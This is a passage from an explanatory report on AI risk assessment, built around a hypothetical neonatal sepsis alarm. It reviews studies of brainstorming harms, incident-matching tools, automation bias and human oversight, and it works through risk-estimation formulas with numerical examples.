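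The stories may not explain all of this large difference. Both story groups saw five extra tutorial slides on using stories to think about harms and benefits. The discussion group also had more time and received prompts such as "What could go wrong?", and the extra time and prompts might have helped without any story. Four of its 17 types of harm each came from a single answer. The two people who sorted the harms agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

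The reported statistical certainty also looks exaggerated. Zhao and colleagues give t statistics above 300 for these comparisons, when 2 or 3 is usually enough to call a difference significant. A study of 45 people can hardly produce such values, which probably result from resampling the same answers many times and treating each resample as new data.

#### Brainstorming in teams

Most tools of this kind support one person at a time, but design decisions usually involve a team. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied teams of four to seven people who met in person. Some used a Futures Wheel, in which the team imagines that the product has become common and asks what would follow, and then what would follow from that. On the neonatal ward, a team might reason that nurses would check infants less often once they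 trusted the alarm, and that new nurses would then never learn to recognise the early signs. Other teams used Empathy Mapping, choosing one person and writing down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Some teams had no set method.

The researchers first held five workshops with 28 people to design an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1. They then ran ten more workshops with 54 people, in which half the teams had the assistant. Six of these teams considered a chatbot companion, and four considered a system that monitors patients and helps allocate kidneys for transplant.

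| | Benefits | Risks | Ways to reduce risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, with AI | 68 | 96 | 78 | 242 |
| Chatbot, without AI | 29 | 80 | 54 | 163 |
| Kidneys, with AI | 33 | 46 | 59 | 138 |
| Kidneys, without AI | 27 | 42 | 29 | 98 |

For the chatbot, the teams with AI wrote down 48% more ideas. For the kidney system, Govers and colleagues report an increase of 22%, but their own counts give 41%. These totals include benefits and remedies as well as risks. The number of risks rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system, so someone who wants to find harms should not rely on the totals.

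Five raters judged each idea. For the chatbot, the AI-assisted ideas scored better on six of eight measures, including plausibility and the severity of the risks, but not on novelty or uniqueness. For the kidney system, they scored better mainly on how specific the risks were to the system and how effective the remedies were. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, so their views on what could plausibly go wrong in a transplant programme carry limited weight. The study compared only three teams against three for the chatbot and two against two for the kidney system, so one well-informed participant could have changed the result. The workshops took place in mid-2025, and current models may be more useful on specialised medical topics than GPT-4.1 was.

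An early version of the assistant offered ideas unprompted, and participants found it intrusive and "patronising". The final version gave hints on request, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. Teams used it mostly when they were stuck or short of time. One participant noticed that under time pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said". The risks the assistant suggested mostly concerned what the model could or could not do, while people thought more about society and the long term. It therefore makes sense for a team to write its own list first, then use the assistant to group the ideas and look for gaps.

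The AI-assisted teams found more risks in the chatbot than the other teams did, and raters considered those risks more severe. Yet after discussing the chatbot, members of the AI-assisted teams felt less anxious about it than members of the other teams, and more comfortable recommending it to a friend or relative (an average of 2.74 out of 5, against 1.97). This result should worry anyone who uses such workshops to judge safety. Perhaps the teams felt reassured because they had also thought of more remedies, but nobody had tested whether the remedies worked.

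#### Stories for people who see no problem

Nahar and colleagues wanted to reach developers who were unwilling to think about AI's impact, unlike most people who join workshops on the subject. They built a system that writes "sticky stories" about a developer's own product. The stories are designed to be concrete, severe, surprising, relevant and diverse. In their opening example, a maintenance model delays repairs to a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift then breaks down, and the one employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

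The researchers advertised their study as one about evaluating machine learning in general, so that it would not attract only enthusiasts. The 29 participants looked for harms in their own projects, first without stories and then with either sticky stories or ordinary ones generated from a simple prompt. The average time on the task rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes for participants who read sticky stories, and from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes for those who read ordinary ones. The sticky-story group also added an average of 1.38 categories of harm that they had not found in the first task, compared with 0.31 for the other group.

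One participant, who worked on code generation, had spent two minutes on the first task and listed no harms. Although they called a sticky story "hypothetically possible, but very implausible", it led them to acknowledge a real weakness, that a model could become too closely fitted to English and handle other code less well.

Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that extra time can be a sign of confusion as well as thought. Sticky stories are also a poor guide to which harms are likely, because the last step in generating them is to pick those with the most severe harm. In a separate check, 89% of sticky stories were relevant to the product, compared with 98% of ordinary ones, partly because some sticky stories were too dramatic. A team could use them to start a discussion, but should not use them to decide which risks come first. Only nine people answered a follow-up survey two months later,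 too few to show whether the stories led to different designs.

### Learning from past incidents

A past incident, unlike a story, shows that a particular chain of events can happen. Rowe and colleagues report that a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists more than 17,000 incidents, which it collects from international news using language models. The AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit reports, has over 1,600. These totals depend so much on how each collection works that neither can show how often AI causes harm.

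A developer has no time to read thousands of reports, most of which would be irrelevant, so RiskLens is meant to select the useful ones. Tang and colleagues gathered 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products.

#### How RiskLens matches a product to incidents

GPT-4o reads the description of each product and incident and fills in eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the main users. To score an incident for a product, RiskLens adds up:

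- a weight for each feature that the product and the incident have in common
- a further weight multiplied by the similarity of their descriptions
- a constant

The logistic function, which the sepsis model also uses, turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1. RiskLens then shows the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model adds scenarios for the new product, possible remedies, and ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

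Of the eight weights, the largest is 1.18, for a match on technology type, and the smallest is 0.49, for a match on how people interact with the product. An incident with a sum of −1 and no match on technology type would score 0.27. If the technology type also matched, the sum would be 0.18 and the score 0.54.

#### What the win rate means

GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on six aspects, such as contextual relevance. RiskLens learned its weights by predicting the average rating for 40,000 of these pairs, and Tang and colleagues kept the other 10,000 to check the predictions. They then compared RiskLens's recommendations with those of a simpler program that considered only how similar the descriptions were. GPT-4o, which was not told which program made each recommendation, rated RiskLens's as more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%).

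For a digital wallet called Fryda, RiskLens recommended an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations and account details. The simpler program suggested a dispute over the images Adobe used to train its image generator. The wallet's developers could learn more from the chatbot incident.

The win rate is still weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-4o both supplied the training ratings and judged the results. A high score mainly shows that RiskLens learned what GPT-4o rates as relevant. As a check, one researcher judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the judgements, which agreed with GPT-4o's in 86% of cases. That is encouraging, but the sample was small and both researchers had worked on the project.

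The 86.2% also comes from an early version of the collection with only 346 incidents. In a later test with 150 newer products, RiskLens won 85.3% of comparisons, so its advantage did not depend on the products from the first period. A revised version won 91.4%, but Tang and colleagues had also changed the judge's criteria, so the increase does not show how much the program improved.

#### The study with 21 participants

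Tang and colleagues also asked 21 graduate students and researchers with AI experience to try RiskLens. Each chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, explored the recommended incidents and then revised the diagram. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, rigour and confidence.

There was no control group, so the improvement could have come from spending longer on the task, and no one else rated the plans. One participant had begun with a "gut feeling" and said that being able to point to descriptions and sources "made my decision feel more defensible". Pointing to a past incident is useful if it applies to the product, but otherwise it makes a poor estimate look well founded.

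The participants' criticisms were more informative than their ratings. One pointed out that an incident involving the use of data without consent may not apply to a company that has obtained consent. Others wanted to know which vulnerable groups an incident had affected and what safeguards were in place. In response, the researchers added 13 features, including the mechanism of the failure. They concluded that users should ask which circumstances made the original failure possible, whether those circumstances exist in the new product, and what would prevent a similar outcome.

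#### Applying an old failure to a new system

The sepsis developers could apply these questions to the care-management algorithm. It failed because it predicted costs as a substitute for health, so the developers would need to ask what stands in for infection in their own training data. This makes the case relevant even though that algorithm chose patients for extra help and theirs detects infections in infants.

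If the records count an infant as infected only after a positive laboratory test, infants whom clinicians tested less often would seem healthier than they were, and the model could learn to miss their infections. The team would check for this problem by comparing testing rates between groups of infants. They would learn little from the incident if clinicians had tested every infant on a fixed schedule.

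Incident records have gaps that no ranking method can fill, especially for new kinds of product. Autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, made up 1% of the products in Tang and colleagues' collection between May 2023 and October 2024, and 18% between November 2024 and June 2026. A team building an agent today would find few older incidents that resemble its product. Social media may help, since Rowe and colleagues found growing numbers of posts about agents that breach people's privacy or security.

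### Why counting harms is a weak test

The studies of stories, brainstorming and RiskLens measure how many harms people name, how varied or plausible the harms seem, how long people spend on the task, or how satisfied they are with the result. None followed a product into use to see which harms occurred. Zhao and colleagues say that a wider range of harms does not mean that all are equally plausible. Nahar and colleagues do not consider the number of harms very meaningful, because participants may list the same harm several times in slightly different words.

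Suppose one team lists 20 possible harms of the sepsis system, covering privacy, culture, employment and the environment, but forgets that nurses may check infants less often, which could lead to an infant's death. A second team lists only four harms, including this one. The first team would still do better in most of these studies.

A broad list of possible harms has some value early in a project, when adding an item takes little effort and missing a whole category could have serious consequences. But someone has to investigate every item, and time spent on unlikely harms leaves less time for likely ones.

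A better test would compare the list with what happened later. Two measures would be useful:

- Coverage = harms that were named and occurred ÷ all harms that occurred
- Precision = harms that were named and occurred ÷ all harms that were named

Precision and coverage are both flawed measures, because a harm that a team foresees and prevents never occurs. Such a harm would lower the team's precision and add nothing to its coverage, even though preventing it was a success.

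Researchers could avoid this problem by giving teams the original description of a product that later hurt people and checking whether the teams name that harm. The participants must not have heard of the incident, and it must be more recent than the training data of any language model that helps them. Researchers could also check whether the incidents that RiskLens recommends for a product resemble what later went wrong with that product, since Tang and colleagues already have products and incidents with dates.

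## How users' behaviour changes the risk

If nurses check infants less often because the ward has an alarm, the infants' risk changes even though the model stays the same. Nurses at another hospital might keep to their old schedule and treat the alarm as an extra check. The same software could therefore prevent deaths in one hospital and cause them in another.

Which of these happens depends on workplace conditions, such as how many nurses work at night and whether anyone can check an alarm quickly. People defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. A physician who can walk over to the incubator can more easily question an alarm than one who hears about it by telephone.

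### Overreliance, underuse, workarounds and misuse

People over-rely on a system when they depend on its output more than its accuracy justifies. Much of this comes from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting kinds of error. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt.

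| Behaviour | What people do | Example on the neonatal ward |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Depend on the output more than its accuracy justifies | A nurse takes the alarm's silence as proof that an infant is well |
| Underuse | Ignore output that would have helped | After a night of false alarms, a physician dismisses a correct one |
| Workaround | Depart from the official procedure to get the work done | Nurses mute the alarm during feeding because movement sets it off |
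| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Use the system outside its intended purpose, in a way the provider could have expected | Staff connect an infant born at 36 weeks to a system meant for infants born at 32 weeks or earlier |

These categories overlap, because misuse depends on what the provider has said the system is for. Muting the alarm is a workaround, and also misuse if the instructions say to leave the sound on. Overreliance can occur without misuse, since a nurse who assumes nothing is wrong because the alarm is silent may be following the instructions.

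The European draft standard *AI Risk Management* defines a system's intended purpose to include what the provider says in promotional and sales material. If the provider promises in a brochure that the alarm lets a ward manage with fewer checks at night, a hospital that reduces its checks accordingly is using the system as intended. The provider would then have to count infections missed as a result as a risk of normal use, even if the manual contains a warning against relying on the alarm.

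Under the draft, misuse can be intentional or unintentional, and it can also result from interaction with other systems. For example, a hospital's scheduling software might use the model's scores to assign fewer nurses to infants with low scores. The ward would then depend heavily on the model, even though no clinician had decided to trust it. A provider that has seen this happen at one hospital would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable at another.

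Workarounds can also protect patients. *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article by the human-error consultancy Human Reliability, describes research in intensive care units where nurses sometimes gave a medicine without a prescription, against hospital rules, because a patient needed it urgently and no doctor was available. They considered this less risky if the nurse was experienced and the patient was already taking the drug. An AI prescribing system that enforced the official rules could force a nurse in this situation to delay treatment or work around the software too.

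### When an alarm leads to later treatment

A hypothetical example shows how much the clinicians' attention matters. Suppose 100 infants develop sepsis. Without an alarm, clinicians treat 60 of them in time and 40 late. The hospital then introduces an alarm that detects 50 of the 100 cases, so clinicians must notice the other 50 themselves.

| | Alarm detects | Clinicians notice | Treated late |
|---|---|---|---|
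| No alarm | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Alarm, same attention | 50 | 30 (60% of 50) | 20 |
| Alarm, much less attention | 50 | 5 (10% of 50) | 45 |

The alarm halves the number of late treatments if clinicians still notice 60% of the infections it misses. If they come to rely on it and notice only 10%, five more infants receive late treatment than before the hospital had an alarm.

If *s* is the share of infections the alarm detects and *v* is the share of the remaining infections that clinicians notice in time, then

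late treatments = 100 × (1 − *s*) × (1 − *v*)

With *s* at 0.5, the result is 40 when *v* is 0.2, so the clinicians' share could fall from 60% to 20% before the alarm did more harm than good. An alarm that detected at least 60% of infections could not increase late treatments in this calculation, because at most 40 infants would be treated late even if clinicians noticed none of the infections it missed. Improving the model therefore gives some protection against overreliance.

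The calculation assumes that clinicians respond in time to every correct alarm, that all late treatments are equally harmful, and that false alarms have no effect. Its most doubtful assumption is that the infections the alarm misses are no harder for clinicians to notice than the others. Suppose that all 50 infections the alarm detects are among the 60 that clinicians would have noticed anyway. Even with their full attention, clinicians would notice only ten of the remaining 50, so 40 infants would still receive late treatment, the same number as without the alarm. Any loss of attention would increase that number. Designers therefore need to know which infections the model detects, as well as how many.

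Underuse is less dangerous in this example. If clinicians ignored every alarm but otherwise worked as before, they would treat 40 infants late, the same number as without the alarm. On a real ward, however, staff might check infants less often because they have the alarm, yet ignore it because it is so often wrong.

The simulated alarms in Utrecht give no value for *v*, because no clinician responded to them.

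### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can study such effects by giving professionals wrong advice. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI, with an AI-predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data, or with both.

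Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Good performance meant more concern for emergency patients and less for the others, so a fall of over 100% probably means that participants were more concerned about the non-emergency patients. Nurses who saw the algorithm's misleading predictions got some cases wrong that nurses working alone found easy.

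The annotations made little difference. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction, shown as a solid red bar. If the sepsis developers want the screen to explain each alarm, they would need to test the explanation with wrong alarms as well as correct ones.

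Most participants were students, and they judged records on a screen and could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. The percentages may therefore differ on a hospital ward, but the study also measured unaided work, so it is strong evidence that bad predictions can make people worse at tasks they can already do.

Experienced doctors are also vulnerable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial from the summer of 2025 in which researchers randomly split 44 physicians in Pakistan into two equal groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases.

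In a trial with six cases, physicians offered ChatGPT advice that contained errors in three of them scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than physicians offered correct advice, after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether wrong advice is worse than none. Its error rate was also far higher than a hospital should accept from a working system.

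People can also give too little weight to good advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants. Some chose without AI, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that used both. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

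Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Yet they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI rated that applicant two grades above the other. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

This weak influence still changed which gender participants favoured. They favoured women when they had no AI, showed no preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI, which itself favoured men. The researchers had warned participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but the warning did not prevent it. A group of people can therefore underuse an AI system and still adopt its bias.

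### Studying behaviour before release

Designers can start by watching how people work before the system is introduced, because official procedures may differ from what staff do. In the intensive care research, the observers considered letting nurses record an unprescribed dose so that the software could immediately prompt a doctor to review it. The nurses said the design could never include this, because managers who learned of the practice would forbid it. Observers on a neonatal ward would need to promise not to report individual nurses, or they may see them follow only the official procedures.

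Observations should include nights and weekends, when fewer people are available to respond. They could record how often nurses look at an infant without touching any equipment, since the hospital's database would not record these checks and the alarm might replace them.

#### Mapping the shared work

The next step is to write down which tasks people do and which the software does. Human Reliability uses SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Analysis), which breaks work into steps and looks for ways each could go wrong. A short version for the sepsis system might be:

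1. The model estimates the likelihood of sepsis every hour.
2. The system sounds an alarm if the likelihood passes the threshold.
3. A nurse examines the infant and calls a physician.
4. The physician decides whether to order tests or start antibiotics.
5. Nurses continue to check infants for whom no alarm has sounded.

A team could easily leave out the fifth step because the software plays no part in it, but *v* in the calculation depends on it. The analysts then consider each step, much as STPA examines unsafe control actions. For example, a sensor might come loose while the screen still shows the last low likelihood, so nurses believe the system is working. Human Reliability also includes "takeover failures", in which people cannot resume control when the AI fails. If the sepsis system crashed one night, nurses who had never worked without it might not know how often to check each infant.

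#### Testing with the people who will use it

Clinicians can give useful feedback on a proposed design, and University of York guidance suggests asking them when checking requirements about clinicians' control. A nurse can say that a button is too small or that an alarm sounds like the one on the infusion pump. But opinions cannot replace a test, since Morey and colleagues found that participants did not reliably recognise when the predictions were wrong.

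The international usability standard for medical devices, IEC 62366-1, requires manufacturers to evaluate how intended users handle situations in which a mistake could cause harm. For the sepsis system, participants in this evaluation should include night staff and temporary nurses as well as the physicians who helped design the system. Some of the simulated infants should develop infections that the alarm misses. If half the nurses worked without the alarm, the team could compare how many of these infections each group noticed to estimate the change in *v*.

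Morey and colleagues call their version of this approach Joint Activity Testing. They recommend testing people with AI that performs well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results for each level separately. A tool that slightly improves 95 decisions and ruins five could have a good average score and still be too dangerous to use. They acknowledge that these tests take longer and cost more than testing an algorithm alone.

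A short test may also miss overreliance that develops over months. Designers can partly address this by starting the test with a run of correct output, so that participants have a reason to trust the system before it fails. A later trial on the ward can show more. *AI Risk Management* allows real-world testing to include a usability study, but participants may have to give informed consent, and parents would have to decide for their infants.

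The hospital needs to keep measuring after release. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* cites a review of 14 systems in clinical use, only one of which had a published accuracy figure from after its introduction. Even that figure would not show whether nurses had become less attentive.

### The human in the loop

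*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes Article 14 of the EU AI Act, under which human oversight of high-risk systems "shall aim to prevent or minimize" risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Having a person make the final decision, an arrangement known as a human in the loop, does not guarantee that result, although organisations often cite it to defend their AI systems. The physicians in Pakistan could have ignored ChatGPT, and the doctors who made the final enrolment decisions in the care-management study corrected little of the algorithm's bias.

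A reviewer can even increase the number of errors. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which ten are wrong. The reviewer corrects six of those but also overturns nine of the 90 correct ones, leaving 13 wrong decisions instead of ten. The severity of the errors also matters. If the six corrected errors could have killed someone and the nine new ones were trivial, the reviewer might still reduce the risk.

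In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The person overseeing the system needs a way to intervene, access to relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. They also need enough time and skill to use the information and to intervene.

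Several of these were missing in Poland, where employment offices used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Requiring another adviser to approve each result would have done little to fix these problems.

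#### Time and attention

An overseer who has enough time to act may still not be paying attention. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. The driver could have braked, but US investigators also found that Uber's design did not do enough to make sure the driver watched the road. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers automate a task because a machine does it better, then ask a person to check the machine, although people are poor at watching for rare failures.

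#### Information and skill

More information about the model's reasoning does not always help. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants significantly less accurately when wrong recommendations came with limited explanations that were easy to understand. A clinician can test an alarm better with evidence the model lacks, such as an infant's colour or a sudden refusal to feed.

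Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A more recent simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training in radiology gave strong protection, but it included only 20 trainees. Knowledge of medicine may protect people better than knowledge of AI, since the physicians in Pakistan were still misled after 20 hours of AI training.

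#### Authority and incentives

People with the power to override a system may have reasons not to. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but management set volume targets, and many staff processed them without a proper review. Similarly, participants whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. The European Commission's account of that study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that individual oversight needs support from clear guidelines, fairer systems and monitoring of results.

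Critics also argue that oversight can make matters worse. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite Ben Green's view that people cannot perform the oversight governments expect of them, so policies that require it make faulty algorithms look legitimate. They also discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for its failure. These are good reasons to reject oversight as an excuse for releasing a poor system, but weaker reasons to remove the person, since a false alarm that nobody checks could lead directly to unnecessary treatment.

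#### Where oversight can work

Better design can also improve people's judgement. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received the wrong advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating was calculated from the judgements of three other language models.

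The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. Qazi and colleagues tested the cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. If all the models made the same mistake, a green light would make the wrong advice more convincing. Still, the trial is evidence that designers can help people decide when to be sceptical.

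On the neonatal ward, clinicians have a good chance of catching false alarms. An alarm brings a clinician to the infant, where they can check for signs that the model does not use and that they are trained to interpret. They can then avoid an unnecessary blood test, provided the hospital lets them dismiss alarms and they have enough time to examine the infant before the next alarm sounds.

Missed infections are different because no alarm prompts anyone to check the infant. The hospital can rely on the same clinician to catch these errors only if it keeps regular checks for every infant and provides enough staff to do them. The EDPS (2026) recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high. For this system, that would mean reserving staff time for those checks even after months in which the alarm seemed to catch every infection.

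## Estimating risk and deciding what is acceptable

Once a team knows its system's hazards and how people are likely to behave around them, it has to estimate the risk and decide whether to accept it. The team estimates the risk from evidence, such as how often the sepsis model misses infections. Deciding whether to accept that risk also requires a value judgment, because testing the model can't determine how many unnecessary blood tests are worth one infection caught early.

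### Ways of expressing risk

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, trace the traditional definition of risk to Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who in 1981 described it as a set of triplets:

R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

Each triplet contains an accident scenario (s), its likelihood (f) and its consequences (c). The consequences can include several harms, each with its own probability. With invented figures, part of the set for the sepsis system might be:

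| Scenario | Likelihood | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses an infection and clinicians notice it late | 2 in 100 infants | Death or lasting injury for 1 in 10 of them |
| The alarm sounds for a healthy infant | 30 in 100 infants | An unnecessary blood test |
| An outsider gets into the database | 1 in 1,000 per year | Loss of privacy for every infant in the records |

The result is a list, so a reader can see which harms the team considered and challenge any of them. The likelihoods in this table are not all comparable, because two are per infant and one is per year.

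Makers of medical devices commonly split the probability of harm into two parts. P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. For the missed infection, P₁ is 0.02 and P₂ is 0.1:

probability of harm = 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

That is two infants in every 1,000. The split is useful because different people can reduce each part. The developers could lower P₁ by improving the model, and the hospital could lower P₂ by giving antibiotics faster once someone notices the infection.

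The team has to state exactly where the hazardous situation begins. If it begins as soon as the alarm fails to sound for an infected infant, even if a nurse notices the infection in time, P₁ might be 0.05 and P₂ 0.04. The product is still 0.002, but anyone who compared only the P₁ values would think the risk had more than doubled.

Flehmig and colleagues also discuss a formula from Dan Hendrycks's 2024 textbook on AI safety, which adds together the risks from all hazardous events, *h*:

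Risk = Σ P(h) × severity(h) × exposure(h) × vulnerability(h)

The last two factors prompt a team to consider how often people encounter a hazard and how easily it hurts them, but they also make it easy to count the same thing twice. In the example, late treatment injures as many as 1 in 10 preterm infants, partly because they are fragile. A team that also multiplied by a high vulnerability score would be counting their fragility again.

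### Adding people and organisations to the equation

Flehmig and colleagues reviewed standards, textbooks and recent research, and found no risk formula with an explicit term for how people, technology and organisations interact. They therefore proposed one:

R = STA × {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}

Sociotechnical alignment (STA) can take any value above 0 up to 2. A value below 1 means that the AI system, its operators and the organisation work well together, which reduces the risk. A value of 1 has no effect, and a higher value increases the risk. STA depends on the operators' competence and trust, the organisation's training and safety culture, and technical factors such as whether operators know the AI's limits.

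Flehmig and colleagues use a system for refuelling ships with liquid hydrogen as a case study. An AI model predicts whether escaping hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. Its warning gives operators in a control room time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. They compare a basic design with one that also monitors the AI and checks its inputs. In a traditional analysis, these additions would typically lower the estimated risk, because the AI would miss fewer leaks. Flehmig and colleagues argue that the additions could increase risk if the monitoring is poorly explained, or if operators don't know what to do when the monitor and the AI disagree.

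An ordinary event tree, which multiplies the probabilities along each branch, can already represent this. Suppose the AI in the basic design misses 10% of dangerous leaks, and operators fail to act on 10% of its correct warnings. They then fail to act on 19% of leaks:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

The additions cut the AI's misses to 2%, but the extra messages confuse the operators, who now fail to act on 25% of correct warnings:

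0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.265

The emergency shutdown would now have to deal with 26.5% of leaks.

Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional equation can include such effects, but they worry that analysts will neglect them because no term represents them. Their three groups of factors would make a good checklist for building the tree. STA is less convincing as a multiplier. An analyst who has already estimated how operators respond would count their behaviour twice by applying it. It also has the same value for every scenario, although poor training might matter much more for a confusing warning than for a burst pipe. Its upper limit of 2 is arbitrary. In the earlier example, nurses who came to rely on the alarm paid less attention, and late treatments rose from 20 to 45, which is more than double.

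The case study compares the two designs without measuring STA for either. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not validate STA and that nobody yet knows how to weight its parts.

### Where the numbers come from

A team can estimate P₁ before any hospital uses the sepsis system. Suppose hospital records show that 10% of infants develop sepsis, tests on past data show that the model misses half of these infections, and nurses in a simulation notice 40% of the missed infections too late. Then

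P₁ = 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02

The last figure is the least reliable, because nurses may behave differently after a year with the alarm. P₂ would come from studies of infants who received treatment late. For a product with no close predecessor, a team can estimate risk from incidents involving similar products, failure rates for individual parts, and experts' judgement. For risks to rights, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) bases estimates on past cases and scenarios.

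#### Defining the event

A probability is of little use unless the team states what it refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, or that it will rain for about 40% of today. On the second reading, it is almost certain to rain at some point today.

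The same ambiguity can make an AI system look safe. Suppose each hourly estimate by the sepsis model has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an injury. A ward with 20 infants receives 175,200 estimates a year, so its chance of at least one injury is about 16%. Fifty such wards would average almost nine injuries a year in total. A provider could truthfully report any of these figures, but only the last indicates how many injuries to expect if many hospitals bought the system.

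Harm can also accumulate in one person. Gasiola and colleagues point out that each post on a social media platform may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but thousands may affect it a lot. Assessing each post separately would miss the cumulative effect.

#### When there are no numbers

If a trial with 300 infants produces no injuries, it is reasonable to believe that the probability of injury is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the true probability were 1%, a trial of this size would still have about a 5% chance of producing no injuries (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An assessor who used the observed frequency as the probability would wrongly estimate the risk as zero, however severe the injury.

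Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider could exploit the zero estimate by collecting little data, since harms that nobody observed would count as impossible. They call this "risk hacking". Using the upper limit removes the incentive, because the provider then needs more data to make the system look safer. If the trial had included only 30 infants, the upper limit would have been about 10% instead of 1%.

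Using the upper limit is cautious, but because every new system starts with little data, a hospital that always did so might reject an alarm that would have saved infants. It could instead start with a small trial in which nurses keep to their old schedule of checks, and extend the trial as the limit falls. Gasiola and colleagues recommend reporting estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would let a reader see how much the conclusion depends on which one is used.

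If nobody can estimate how often the software will fail, the team can assume that it will fail and ask whether P₂ alone is low enough. This works when people or equipment can reliably catch the failure. It does not help with events such as someone using an AI system to create a biological weapon, which have no past cases to count and could have extreme consequences.

### What multiplication leaves out

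The usual way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them for each possible harm and add the results, which gives the expected risk. For example, a 1 in 10 chance of a harm of severity 1 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of severity 100 both have an expected risk of 0.1.

Among 1,000 infants, the first risk would cause about 100 small harms, such as unnecessary blood tests, and the second would cause about one very serious injury. The two products are equal only because someone judged the injury to be exactly 100 times as bad as the test. If a parent thought it was 10,000 times as bad, the second risk would be 100 times as large as the first. As with risk priority numbers, the arithmetic can make a judgement about values look like a measurement.

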